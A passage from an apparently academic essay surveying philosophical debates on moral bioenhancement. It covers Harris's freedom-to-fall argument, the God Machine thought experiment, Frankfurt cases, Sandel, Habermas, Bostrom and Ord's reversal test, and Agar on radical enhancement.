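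So intelligence seems to make people better at cooperating when cooperation is in their interest. That is valuable, since trade and many treaties work this way, but it is prudence rather than concern for others. People alive in 2150 can't reward or punish anyone living today, so this kind of cooperation would do little for them.

Persson and Savulescu warned in their 2008 article that cognitive enhancement would also increase people's power to do harm. Suppose one person in 100,000 would release a deadly virus if they could, and 10,000 people have the skill. If skill and malice are unrelated, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.1. If enhancement gave a million people the skill, the expected number would be 10. Harris's hope that cleverer people would also handle dangers better is only a partial answer if harming is easier than helping. The warning is strongest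 for a few dangerous skills and is a poor reason to oppose improving people's reasoning in general.

### Genes and implants

No one can yet use the more permanent technologies to change a moral trait deliberately. Surgeons use deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver a current, to treat Parkinson's disease, but Dubljevic's review found no evidence that it affects moral behaviour. Newer experimental implants let paralysed people control a computer by thinking about moving. These implants read brain signals and do not alter motives.

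Gene editing works best on diseases caused by a single faulty gene. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disorder using an editing therapy designed for him alone. Traits such as altruism and aggression are much harder targets, because they depend on upbringing and on very many genetic variants with tiny effects. Editing embryos would also pass any mistakes on to later generations. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos in 2018, other scientists condemned him, and a court later sent him to prison.

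Embryo selection is closer to ordinary use. Parents who have IVF can already pay companies to rank their embryos by genetic risk of disease, and some companies also predict intelligence. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that picking the top-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. Better genetic data could raise that figure, but predictions of moral traits are far weaker. Selection is also slow, since a child from an embryo chosen today could not vote until the mid-2040s, which is late for the dangers that Persson and Savulescu have in mind.

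## Freedom to do wrong

Even if researchers found a drug that reliably made people less violent, Harris would have another reason to object to it. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that not even God could have made wrongdoing impossible and still left people free. His argument against moral bioenhancement runs as follows:

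1. An act is virtuous only if the person could have chosen to do wrong instead.
2. Moral bioenhancement would make some wrong choices impossible.
3. People who had undergone it would therefore show no virtue in avoiding those wrongs.
4. The freedom to do wrong is worth more than the harm that removing it would prevent.
5. So people should not use moral bioenhancement.

Harris writes in support of the first premise, "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He says little about the fourth premise in his 2011 paper, but without it the argument shows only that moral bioenhancement has a drawback.

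Suppose Martin is furious about his mother's will and plans to poison his brother David, who inherited everything. A police officer could arrest Martin before he uses the poison. A doctor could give him a drug that calms his anger. A friend could persuade him that the will was fair. Or his parents and teachers could have taught him to control his temper and imagine what other people feel. Harris worries about measures that make the wrong choice impossible. He doesn't object to persuasion or education, which give Martin reasons and leave the choice to him. Laws do the same, since the prospect of prison is one more reason not to kill.

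### Whether a drug removes the choice

Premise 2 is false of most proposed treatments. A drug that reduced Martin's anger would make him less likely to poison David, but he could still do it. Harris has since conceded much of this. *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* (Diéguez and Véliz, 2017) quotes later papers in which he accepts that moral enhancement would remove only part of people's freedom, and that some forms of it would leave room for freedom. He later objected that drugs acting directly on attitudes bypass reasoning. In his view, people should be able to decide for reasons whether to do wrong, and to keep checking whether their values do any good.

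This version of the objection applies to only some drugs. Douglas (2013), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, imagines a treatment that gives him a powerful desire to donate to charity, and he accepts that it might take away some of his freedom. But a treatment that weakened the emotional biases that distort his reasoning, or his temptation to act against his own sincere judgment, need not restrict his freedom at all. Persson and Savulescu say they want people to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it. A drug that clouded Martin's awareness of David's suffering could not make him more sympathetic in this sense.

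As with the foreman who hits young workers, the strength of Harris's complaint depends a lot on what Martin believes. It has some force only if Martin thinks David deserves to die, because the drug then works against Martin's judgment.

### What the God Machine does

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a computer that would make some wrong choices impossible, though they doubt anyone will ever build it. The God Machine monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds. It intervenes only to prevent gravely immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When it detects that someone is about to decide to commit one, or has just decided to, it makes that person change his mind or forget the idea without noticing the intervention. It does not interfere with petty theft or tax evasion, because its inventors think interference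 with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent a greater evil.

Just as Martin was about to decide to poison David, the God Machine would make the plan seem stupid to him. He would believe he had changed his own mind.

Harris calls the machine horrific. He compares living under it to selling oneself into slavery, and says it would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that whatever someone might learn from torturing a child is not worth the child's pain. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". They also reject the comparison to slavery, because the machine would leave people free to do almost everything they do now. They think it is closer to a system of laws, but admit that it goes further, since people can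 break a law.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's rules and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing innocent people without their consent, would stay forbidden for ever. If the members started to decide otherwise, the machine would change their minds as well. Some constitutions also place certain rights beyond amendment, but legislators can still want to change them and argue for it. Under the God Machine, people would still make moral judgments every day, but they would have permanently given up the final say on the gravest questions.

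### Acting freely without an alternative

The God Machine is also meant to refute premise 1. It is modelled on a thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. In the thought experiment, Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones hesitates. Jones shoots Smith without hesitating, for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he still seems responsible for it. Frankfurt concluded that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.

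Persson and Savulescu apply this to good conduct. Suppose Martin's sister Anna also inherited nothing. She thinks it over and decides to forgive David. The God Machine would have stopped her from deciding to kill him, but it never needed to. She reasoned exactly as she would have without the machine, so she seems to deserve the same credit. If she does deserve it, a person can act virtuously without being free to do wrong.

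The comparison works for Anna but not for Martin. Black stays idle in Frankfurt's story, whereas the machine changes Martin's mind. Martin is like Jones would have been if Jones had hesitated and Black had taken over, and nobody would hold Jones responsible for that shooting. Persson and Savulescu accept in *Enharrisment* (2016) that the God Machine undermines freedom, and they say it is not a moral enhancement as they use the term. They think the machine might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being.

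In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) accuses Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves. In 2008 they argued that a single maniac could do limitless harm, and that moral enhancement would have to ensure that this did not happen. Now they say that it only strengthens motivation. They can consistently hold that the God Machine is worth having and is not a moral enhancement. But if moral enhancement only strengthens motivation, it would leave people free, and therefore leave some of them dangerous. The machine would stop every murderer, but only by taking away the freedom that Persson and Savulescu say moral enhancement can preserve.

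The comparison with Frankfurt's case is also weak because Jones does not know about Black, whereas people who had built a God Machine and elected an assembly to review it would know it existed. If Aristotle is right that people choose only among things they think are in their power, then once Anna knows she cannot murder David, she cannot really choose not to. She also cannot tell whether she forgave him unaided or the machine altered her thoughts. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that nobody living under the machine would have good grounds for praising themselves or anyone else for refraining from a grave wrong. This may be a small loss, since people rarely expect praise for not committing murder.

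### Freedoms that people lose without noticing

Harris thinks Anna would lose something important even if she knew nothing about the machine. He asks us to imagine someone who never tries to travel after officials secretly cancel her passport. He also imagines seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they need it, not knowing that someone has replaced the pills with sugar. They have lost the freedom to decide when to die, even if they never try to take the pills.

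Harris had earlier compared a person living under such a mechanism to a man in a room he does not know is locked. The man is not free to leave, even if he never tries the door. Persson and Savulescu answered that if he wants to stay, he stays freely, because he reasons just as he would if the door were open. In reply, Harris cites John Locke, who used the example in the seventeenth century and held that such a man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave.

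Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different things. The man is responsible for staying, which supports Frankfurt, and he lacks an option he believes he has, which supports Harris. But a reasonable person might want a passport or a supply of painkillers. To get from these examples to premise 4, Harris has to explain why it would be bad for Anna to lose the ability to murder her brother.

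Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, interprets Harris as holding that a moral agent's choices must make a difference to what happens in the world. Under the God Machine, Anna's decision makes no such difference, because David survives whatever she decides. Pugh connects this with Aristotle's view that a good human life consists in using one's virtues, not merely having them. If this is right, the machine would harm even people who never want to do wrong, because it would deprive them of part of a good life.

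Pugh doubts that the argument succeeds. David lives either way, but Anna still controls whether this is because of her own decision or because of the machine, and responsibility may require no more control than that. On another common view, responsibility requires only that she act from a mind that responds to reasons. The Aristotelian reading also gives victims a strong claim, because Aristotle thought a good life requires, as well as virtue, friends and some resources, which other people's crimes can take away.

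### When wrongdoing is a remote option

Diéguez and Véliz defend moral enhancement without relying on Frankfurt. They point out that a well-brought-up person hardly ever considers committing a serious crime, and nobody thinks this makes her less free than a criminal. Aristotle's virtuous person does what is right without feeling tempted to do otherwise. Europe's murder rate has fallen a great deal over the centuries, partly because of better education and living standards, but it would be absurd to say that this has made Europeans less free.

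They also imagine Jane, who has one dollar to spend in a shop with 99 items. If she has no rats and would buy the same chocolate either way, adding a bag of rat poison to the shelves makes no difference to her freedom. Enhancement might even give people more options. Someone who hates a rival may think that she must either leave town or kill him. With less fear and hatred, she might see that she could also talk to him or make amends. In Martin's case, a drug might do what his friend was trying to do and let him think of contesting the will.

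These examples are persuasive about drugs that change what people are inclined to do. They do not cover the God Machine, because an option that someone would never take is different from one that she cannot take. A well-brought-up woman would not steal, but she could if her child were starving. The rat poison example is also convenient because the poison is useless to Jane. The next customer may have rats, and an act that is nearly always wrong may occasionally be right. This matters less as the list of blocked acts narrows to ones like torturing a child, since it is hard to think of a case in which someone would need the freedom to do that.

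How people acquire good character may also matter. The well-brought-up woman has had years to question what her parents taught her, whereas a drug could change Martin overnight. Diéguez and Véliz accept that manipulating people without their consent could reduce or destroy their autonomy, especially before they have had time to reflect. Their defence is therefore strongest for treatments that people choose.

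### Little Alex

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller bases his objection to moral enhancement on Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Its violent young narrator, Alex, undergoes the "Ludovico technique", a form of aversion therapy. Afterwards he feels sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention, and he cannot carry it out. Hauskeller argues, roughly, that Alex now behaves well only because he has to, and that readers feel he has lost something valuable, namely the freedom to choose between good and evil. On his argument, this freedom must therefore be valuable in itself, even for someone who uses it badly, and moral enhancement would destroy it in everyone else too.

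The novel is a poor example of what most defenders of enhancement propose. Pugh distinguishes the freedom to decide what to do (freedom of choice) from the freedom to do it (freedom of action). The prison chaplain says that Alex has lost the power to choose, but Alex still decides to hurt people and then finds that he can't. He has lost his freedom of action, and his motives are as bad as before, so the technique is not a moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, which requires better motives. To take away Alex's freedom of choice, the doctors would have to alter his feelings so that he never decided to be violent.

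The distinction also applies to the ways of saving David. An arrest removes Martin's freedom to act but leaves him free to go on wanting David dead, while the God Machine removes his freedom to choose. Some philosophers think only the loss of free choice is serious, so they can approve of the arrest and reject the machine. As Pugh reads him, Harris can't easily take this position, because he values free choice only together with the power to act on it.

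Danaher, in a separate paper on Hauskeller's argument, denies that moral freedom is good in itself. He thinks it acts like a catalyst, making good deeds better and bad deeds worse. If freedom were good in itself, a freely chosen murder would have one good feature that a murder committed under hypnosis lacked. But most people think the freely chosen murder is worse. Danaher also doubts that moral enhancement would remove moral freedom.

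On Danaher's view, the value of being free to do a particular wrong depends on how people would use that freedom. Suppose that freely resisting the temptation to murder has a value of 1, committing murder has a value of −1,000, and being stopped by a machine has a value of 0. Leaving people free is then better only if fewer than about one in a thousand of those tempted would commit murder. If the wrong is instead a small lie with a value of −2, leaving people free is better as long as more than two-thirds of them resist. Nobody knows the real values, but these examples support a machine that prevents murder and ignores small lies. They do not support Hauskeller's position, which requires freedom to be worth having even when people misuse it terribly.

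Hauskeller also has an argument that does not depend on Alex. According to Pugh, he objects that moral enhancement would put some people in control of how others think and feel. People might then stop seeing themselves as free and equal, and become mere means to the end of morality. Sparrow makes a related point about domination. A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes all his life, but he is not free, because the master could stop him at any time. Anna would be in a similar position under the God Machine, even if it never changed her thoughts. This is a better objection than the appeal to the freedom to fall, because it explains what law-abiding people would lose without claiming that they need to be able to commit murder.

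### Voluntary and compulsory treatment

If control by other people is the problem, consent should make a large difference. Suppose Martin knows he has a violent temper and, while calm, asks his doctor for the drug. Douglas compares such choices to those of a habitual adulterer who avoids temptation, or of someone who sets his television to flash images of poverty, too briefly to notice, so that he will feel more sympathy for the poor. Harris allows these methods because the person understands what he is doing and has chosen it for good reasons. As Pugh points out, the same is true of Martin when he chooses the drug. Harris therefore has little reason to object to voluntary treatment, provided it does what Martin expects.

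Voluntary treatment will not reach everyone who is dangerous, but in *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015), Savulescu says that it is usually best to let people choose. He gives the example of sex offenders who can get earlier parole by accepting drugs that reduce their sex drive. Whether that choice is voluntary depends on what would have happened without the offer. The offer gives the offender an extra option if his sentence is fair and would have been the same without it, but it is a threat if the court lengthened his sentence to make the drug more attractive.

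Savulescu adds that if a treatment were safe, very effective and uncontroversially good, governments should make it compulsory, as they do with education. Harris agrees that there might then be good reasons for compulsion, and says that they disagree about safety and effectiveness. This is a surprising concession from a defender of the freedom to fall. Harris could say that a treatment that removed this freedom would not count as effective, but then the comparison with school becomes harder to sustain, because Martin can't argue with a drug he was forced to take the way children can argue with their teachers.

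A prison wall also restrains an offender without appealing to his reason. Pugh notes that states already use methods that bypass reasoning. An American naval prison once painted its holding cells a shade of pink because studies had suggested that the colour reduced aggression. Some countries keep offenders in prison after they have served their sentences, purely because they are likely to reoffend. What philosophers call the parity principle holds that people should judge a treatment by its harms and benefits, not by whether it uses a drug or physical confinement.

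Pugh thinks this creates a dilemma for critics of compulsory treatment. They must show that the treatment violates a freedom valuable enough to outweigh the harm it prevents. But pink paint may violate the same freedom, and hardly anyone thinks painting a cell is a terrible wrong. Critics can partly escape the dilemma by treating control over people's minds as a matter of degree. Prisoners can see the paint, its effects are probably weak, and they leave it behind when they leave the cell. A drug that permanently changed Martin's feelings would give the state far more power over him. This explains why a forced drug needs a stronger justification than paint does, but it does not show that the drug is always worse than prison. Twenty years in a cell would also change Martin and take away much more of his freedom of action.

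### The victim's freedom and the offender's

Murder takes away every freedom the victim has. Savulescu and Persson rely on this when they defend the God Machine, which would make serious crimes impossible. In a passage that *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes, they point out that the law already forbids these crimes and argue that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss from preventing them. The philosopher David DeGrazia likewise warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, since moral behaviour matters a great deal however free it is. According to Pugh, Harris nonetheless holds that liberty should take precedence.

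Harris does not apply this to individual emergencies. He admires Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered the bomber on Flight 253 and so took away the man's freedom to kill 290 people. By the same reasoning, Harris should be glad if a police officer arrests Martin. Martin's interest in being able to poison his brother counts for almost nothing against David's life, so premise 4 is false if it compares only the two of them.

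An arrest restricts one man, on evidence that a court can examine, and leaves his mind alone. The God Machine would read and control the minds of billions of people to stop a small minority. The rest could never be sure that their thoughts were their own, and they could not change the rules they lived under. They would lose much more than the freedom to murder. That loss might still be justified if it prevented an attack that would kill most of humanity, since the dead have no freedom at all. It is much harder to justify for ordinary murders, many of which police, schools and voluntary treatment could prevent while restricting everyone's freedom far less.

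## Human limits, dignity and the loss of humanity

Some critics object to enhancement even when people choose it freely and it works as intended. They think human limits, such as ageing, dependence and the inability to choose one's own children, protect something morally valuable. They disagree about what that is, and some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

### Values for those who remake people

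C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. The same aeroplane that carries one person can bomb another, and its owners can refuse to carry anyone. Lewis thought this would also be true of the power to redesign human beings. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, by selective breeding and a perfected psychology, all later generations would have to live with the result. Even in the generation that held this power, a few hundred people would decide for billions. Lewis calls them the Conditioners, and he thinks they would have no values left to guide them:

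1. Parents and teachers have always passed on values that they also had to obey.
2. The Conditioners could give people any conscience they liked, so they would have to choose one.
3. They could not appeal to duty or goodness, because they would be deciding what people will regard as duty and goodness.
4. They could only follow their strongest impulse, which depends on things like heredity, digestion and the weather.
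5. So blind nature would rule the Conditioners, and through them everyone else.

Lewis assumes only that the Conditioners would treat all values as products they can alter, not that they would be wicked. But step 3 does not follow from their power. A psychiatrist who could abolish guilt would still have views about when people ought to feel guilty, and learning how her brain produces those views need not make her give them up. She can judge one value by the others she holds. Lewis himself allows morality to develop from within, as a poet may change a language he loves. Persson and Savulescu's proposal looks like a change of this kind, since they want to strengthen people's motivation to do what they already think is just.

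Lewis's argument is therefore convincing only against people who think every value is optional, but it is still a useful warning about gradual change. If each generation made its children slightly less prone to grief, and judged the change by its own altered feelings, every step could look like an improvement even though the last generation would horrify the first.

The philosopher Hans Jonas shared Lewis's fear that the living would control people not yet born. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answers that later generations will have better technology and could undo any change they disliked. This is plausible for memory or height but less so for motives, because people designed to be content with their motives might never want to change them. Bostrom also wants individuals and parents to make these choices instead of governments. This would prevent a few hundred planners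 from shaping everyone, but each child would still live with a design that someone else chose.

### Being the author of one's life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks that such a child could not see herself as the sole author of her life. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his book *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argues that people can act as moral agents only if they see themselves as responsible for their own life history and see one another as equals by birth. In his view, human dignity exists only in relations of mutual respect and is not a trait like intelligence or blue eyes.

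Suppose Clara's parents select genes that give her great musical talent. If they had made her practise instead, she could have argued with them, and as an adult she could have rejected their ambitions. She can still refuse to play, but she can't undo their choice of genes, and she could never have made a similar choice about them. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* quotes Habermas's description of this influence as "asymmetrical and irrevocable". According to Levy, in *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas would allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

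Bostrom replies that Clara has as much choice over her life as she would if chance had picked her genes. He adds that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological harm to children who learned they were conceived through IVF. Neither reply quite answers Habermas. Habermas accepts that Clara may have as many options as anyone else, but he worries about her relationship with the people who designed her. The evidence from IVF is also weak, because doctors helped parents conceive but did not choose the children's talents.

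Bostrom has a better example. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would want to ban it, although the children could neither consent to this nor undo it. Parents also choose a child's first language and how she spends her early years. If Clara can be the author of her life despite all this, Habermas has to explain why genes are different. He admits that his argument is not conclusive and supports only caution.

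Some of that caution is reasonable, because a design that aims at one particular life is more troubling than one that helps with almost any life. Good health and self-control would be useful to Clara whatever she did, whereas a talent for the violin would come with her parents' expectations. Compassion is a harder case because, although it is useful in most lives, if Clara's parents had selected it, she would be judging their choice with feelings they had chosen. Her approval would be weak evidence that they were right. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of anyone whose parents raised her to be kind.

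### Mastery, humility and solidarity

In *The Case Against Perfection* (The Atlantic, 2004), Sandel rejects the objection that genetic enhancement violates a child's autonomy, since nobody chooses their own genes. He worries more about what designing a child does to the parents. People do not choose their children as they choose their friends, and he thinks this teaches parents to accept what they can't control, or to be "open to the unbidden". He argues that enhancement expresses a drive to master nature that leaves no room for seeing life as a gift.

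Sandel expects enhancement to bring an "explosion" of responsibility, whereas many critics fear it would make people less responsible for what they do. Today a basketball coach can blame a player for standing in the wrong place, but in future the coach might also blame the player for being too short. Parents would have to answer for traits in their children that were once a matter of luck.

Sandel thinks human enhancement would weaken solidarity, which he compares to insurance. Suppose 100 people know that ten of them will need treatment costing £10,000, but not which ten. Each can pay £1,000 into a common fund. If a genetic test identified the ten, the other 90 would have no selfish reason to pay, and the ten would have to find £10,000 each. Similarly, Sandel argues that successful people owe something to the poor partly because talent is luck. If enhancement led the successful to regard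 their talents as achievements, they would think they deserved everything they earned.

But an enhanced child does not earn her genes. She owes them to her parents' money and decisions, which are just as much a matter of luck for her, so the reason for sharing remains. Sandel may be right that people would forget this, but he has little evidence for that prediction about attitudes. The insurance example is about genetic prediction, and tests could cause the same problem even if nobody were enhanced. Governments can forbid insurers to use such tests, and the US Senate had voted to do so when Sandel was writing.

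Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) discusses Sandel's view and offers a more convincing version of it. Even if people took no credit for their own talents, they might hold somebody responsible when others lack them. In most rich countries, having a child with Down's syndrome is now usually a choice, if only the choice not to have a test. Neighbours might therefore become less willing to help such a family, even though the child did not make that choice.

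Sandel's complaint about mastery also applies better to ambitious parents than to people who want to improve their own conduct. He accepts medicine because healing lets natural abilities flourish. A man who takes a drug because he knows he cares too little about strangers is admitting a fault, which looks more like humility than pride.

### Compassion and dependence

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI, defends human limits on religious grounds. Leo, who signed it on 15 May 2026, argues that compassion and love grow through limits. Angelus News' *In Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas, humanity is valued by embracing death* illustrates the idea with a song about two lovers who imagine being vampires. If they could never die, the singer would not feel the need to hold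 his lover's hand.

Leo also argues that treating people as projects to be perfected makes some lives seem less worthy. Byrnes (2026), in *The Enhanced Games are like the Olympics with steroids*, applies the encyclical to a sports competition whose founder wants to build a "new superhumanity". In a more disturbing example from Sandel's essay, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said he would call real stupidity a disease and would like to get rid of it in the lowest 10% of people.

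The argument about compassion shows at most that people need some limits, not all the present ones. Vaccines have removed many occasions for compassion, but hardly anyone wants the diseases to return. It would be perverse to preserve suffering so that others could respond to it. People who lived for 300 healthy years would still depend on others, since they could lose a friend or love someone who did not love them back. Weak sympathy for strangers is also a human limit, and anyone who values compassion has a reason to overcome it.

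Leo's argument about worth is harder to answer. Wanting to improve a trait does not imply thinking less of people who lack the improvement. Parents who treat a child's asthma don't love her less for having it. But Watson's remark shows how easily people can move from one attitude to the other, and parents who refused a popular enhancement might find others treating their child as a mistake. That risk is a reason to protect unenhanced people from discrimination and pressure. Whether it is also a reason to forbid enhancement depends on how well that protection would work, which nobody yet knows.

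Some Catholics also find the encyclical too cautious. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'*, Delio writes that the encyclical's answer to what it means to be human in the age of AI is to "remain", and that this answer is too small for the tradition the encyclical draws on. Teilhard was a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who believed that humanity was still evolving towards God.

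### Human nature and dignity

Leon Kass defends human nature more directly, arguing that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him and that turning him into something more than a man might too. He predicts that complete technical control over human nature would leave people like contented cows, and he cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that Huxley's characters are not enhanced. Their rulers deliberately stunt most of them and condition them not to think for themselves. He also points out that nature gives humans cancer and dementia, as well as tendencies to commit murder and rape.

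In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Allen Buchanan argues that human nature is a poor guide to value. If it means the traits typical of the species, it includes hostility to outsiders as well as generosity, so knowing that a trait is part of human nature does not tell us whether to keep it. We have to judge the trait on other grounds, and the appeal to human nature then adds nothing.

Kass's supporters could reply that human traits form a delicate whole, so that removing a bad one would damage the good ones. Buchanan thinks this gives evolution too much credit. Natural selection leaves organisms with many flaws, and we can often change one trait without ruining the rest. But some changes do harm other traits. The drug that calmed the angry worker, for example, also stopped her from reporting the foreman. This risk justifies examining each proposed change, but not rejecting them all.

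Critics also say that enhancement threatens human dignity. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, meaning a right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character. Future "posthumans", people with abilities far beyond those of anyone alive, could have both. Francis Fukuyama fears that if people stop believing in a special human dignity, equal rights will collapse. Bostrom answers that Western societies once denied full status to women, non-white people and men without property, and that including them did not require excluding anyone else. This precedent is encouraging, but those people had the same range of abilities as the men who already had full status, while posthumans would have far greater abilities than other people.

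The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai for a different idea of dignity, which includes the ability to endure what one did not choose without having to like it. People who could reshape themselves at will might have little use for this ability, though they would still need some of it unless they could also control other people and everything that happened to them.

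### The reversal test

Arguments about human limits often rely on a feeling that people are about right as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check whether this feeling is merely a bias towards the status quo. Their test works like this:

1. Take a trait that varies by degrees, and suppose a critic thinks that increasing it would have bad consequences overall.
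2. Ask her whether decreasing it would have good consequences.
3. If she says yes, her view is consistent, and the test has found no sign of bias.
4. If she says no, she must think the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
5. Ask her why. Very few points on a long scale can have this property, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one of them.
6. If she has no good answer, suspect that she prefers the present level because she is used to it.

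For example, on a hypothetical scale of compassion from 0 to 100, people today are at 50. If the single best level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and things get worse at the same rate on either side of it, then a one-point increase and a one-point decrease would both make things worse only if the best level were within half a point of 50, which has a 1% chance.

Suppose a critic opposes a treatment that would make people slightly more compassionate, because criminals could exploit them more easily. She would probably also oppose making people slightly less compassionate, since they would neglect their neighbours more often. She therefore has to explain why today's level is best.

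She might say that evolution has already found the right balance. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of explanation for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because the heart has much the same function as it always had. The explanation does not work well for compassion, because people now affect strangers on other continents, and because evolution selects for successful reproduction, not for good lives or just societies.

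She could answer better by questioning whether compassion is a single quantity. Stronger feelings for the child in front of us might distract us from thousands of children we never see. An increase might also be good for a callous man but bad for a nurse who is already overwhelmed by her patients' pain. So the test can make it plausible that some increase in some people's compassion would be good, but a doctor couldn't use it to decide what to prescribe.

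Another possible answer is that making the change would be expensive or harmful. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might reasonably keep its system of measurement even though the metric system is better, because switching would be expensive. They also imagine making everyone four inches taller, which would bring little benefit and require new clothes, vehicles and buildings. If a treatment made people more compassionate, the greatest harm from the change might come from treating some people before others, since the untreated could take advantage of the treated. If some people always refused treatment, that harm would be permanent.

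To take such difficulties into account, Bostrom and Ord offer a "double reversal test". Their example is about intelligence, but the test can also be applied to compassion. Suppose a pollutant in the water starts to make everyone a little more callous, and a safe, permanent treatment would bring them back to today's level. Most people would want it. Years later the pollutant begins to disappear, so the treatment will gradually leave people more compassionate than they are today. If they find it absurd to add more of the pollutant to prevent this, they are accepting the increase along with any difficulty in adjusting to it. They should then also be willing to accept the treatment if there had never been any pollution.

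The reversal test concerns only consequences, so it cannot show that a government may treat people without their consent, and it does not address Habermas's claim that designing someone damages the relation between equals. It also does not count against every critic of enhancement. Bostrom and Ord accept that Sandel may pass it, because he seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think.

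It is also much less informative about large changes, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote. On the imaginary scale, a change of 40 points would be bad in both directions if the best level was between 30 and 70, which has a 40% chance. Supporting a small increase while opposing a huge one is therefore not a sign of bias.

### Moderate and radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who earlier defended parents' freedom to choose some of their children's genes, holds a position of this kind. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or slightly beyond the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise them far beyond it.

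Agar argues that much of what people value depends on being human. Spectators care about a great marathon runner partly because they can imagine running as she does. A being that ran a marathon in five minutes would be impressive in the way a car is, but spectators could not imagine themselves in its place. More speed is nearly always better when running is only a way to get somewhere, but it may eventually make running worth less to us if we value running for its own sake. Agar thinks radical enhancement could likewise cut people off from the relationships and projects that give their lives meaning.

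Bostrom and Ord compare radical enhancement to growing up. Children change profoundly as their minds develop, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music. Agar could answer that a child grows into a life her parents already share, whereas a radically enhanced mother might leave her family behind.

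Many moderate steps could add up to a radical change. Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings in which, each time, people receive a treatment and the poison later disappears. Average intelligence ends up far above today's level, and they ask at which step people should have refused. Agar doesn't need to name one, since a man who moves one street further from his friends every year may end up without them even if no single move matters much.

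Agar's case is strongest for people who already have human attachments to lose. It is weaker for those who would be radically enhanced from birth, because on his own view different beings can rightly value different things, and their lives might be very good by their own standards. For compassion, the line between moderate and radical enhancement is fairly clear. Making everyone as compassionate as the kindest people alive would be moderate, and those people show that such lives can go well. Making people care as much about every stranger as about their own children would be radical, and it might end the special love between parent and child.

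### Whether enhanced people would matter more

Radical enhancement might also affect people who are not enhanced. Most people think it is sometimes acceptable to kill mice to develop a medicine for humans, but not to kill humans to develop one for mice. If enhanced people stood as far above us as we stand above mice, they might be entitled to sacrifice us in an emergency.

In a 2013 paper, Agar argues that there is probably a moral status higher than that of persons, which "post-persons" could have. He reasons that stones have no moral status, mice have some and persons have more. We may be unable to describe what would give post-persons this higher status, just as a mouse cannot understand what makes a person special. He concludes that creating them would be wrong because it would expose ordinary people to sacrifices that they are now protected from.

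In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), Buchanan rejects the idea of a moral status higher than personhood. He argues that personhood, like moral agency, has a threshold. Anyone who can respond to moral reasons and be accountable to others has full moral status, and being cleverer or kinder does not raise that status. We already accept this about ordinary differences between people, since we don't think a surgeon may take a dull man's organs to save a genius.

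Agar can say that there might be a second threshold that no one has yet reached, but three examples are weak evidence for a fourth level. Unlike a mouse, a person can give reasons why she should not be sacrificed, and enhancement would not change that. A post-person would understand her better than anyone else could. Agar's conclusion is also puzzling because, if post-persons really mattered more than we do, our reluctance to create them might be just a prejudice in our own favour.

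Enhanced people could treat others badly even if everyone had the same moral status. The lawyer George Annas and two colleagues warned that posthumans might regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. Bostrom expects a continuous range of abilities instead of two hostile species. He points out that the tallest 90% of people could already enslave the shortest 10% but do not. But height is a poor comparison, because being tall gives no great advantage in war or politics.

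Buchanan describes a less violent danger. Societies do not let young children sign contracts or vote, because children do not understand enough about how these things work. If enhanced people made law and business too complicated for ordinary adults to follow, they might restrict ordinary adults' rights for the same reason. They could do this out of kindness, while believing that everyone's interests count equally. Ordinary people would keep their moral status and their capacity for moral judgment, but they would lose much of their authority over their own lives.

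## Deferring to a machine with better moral judgment

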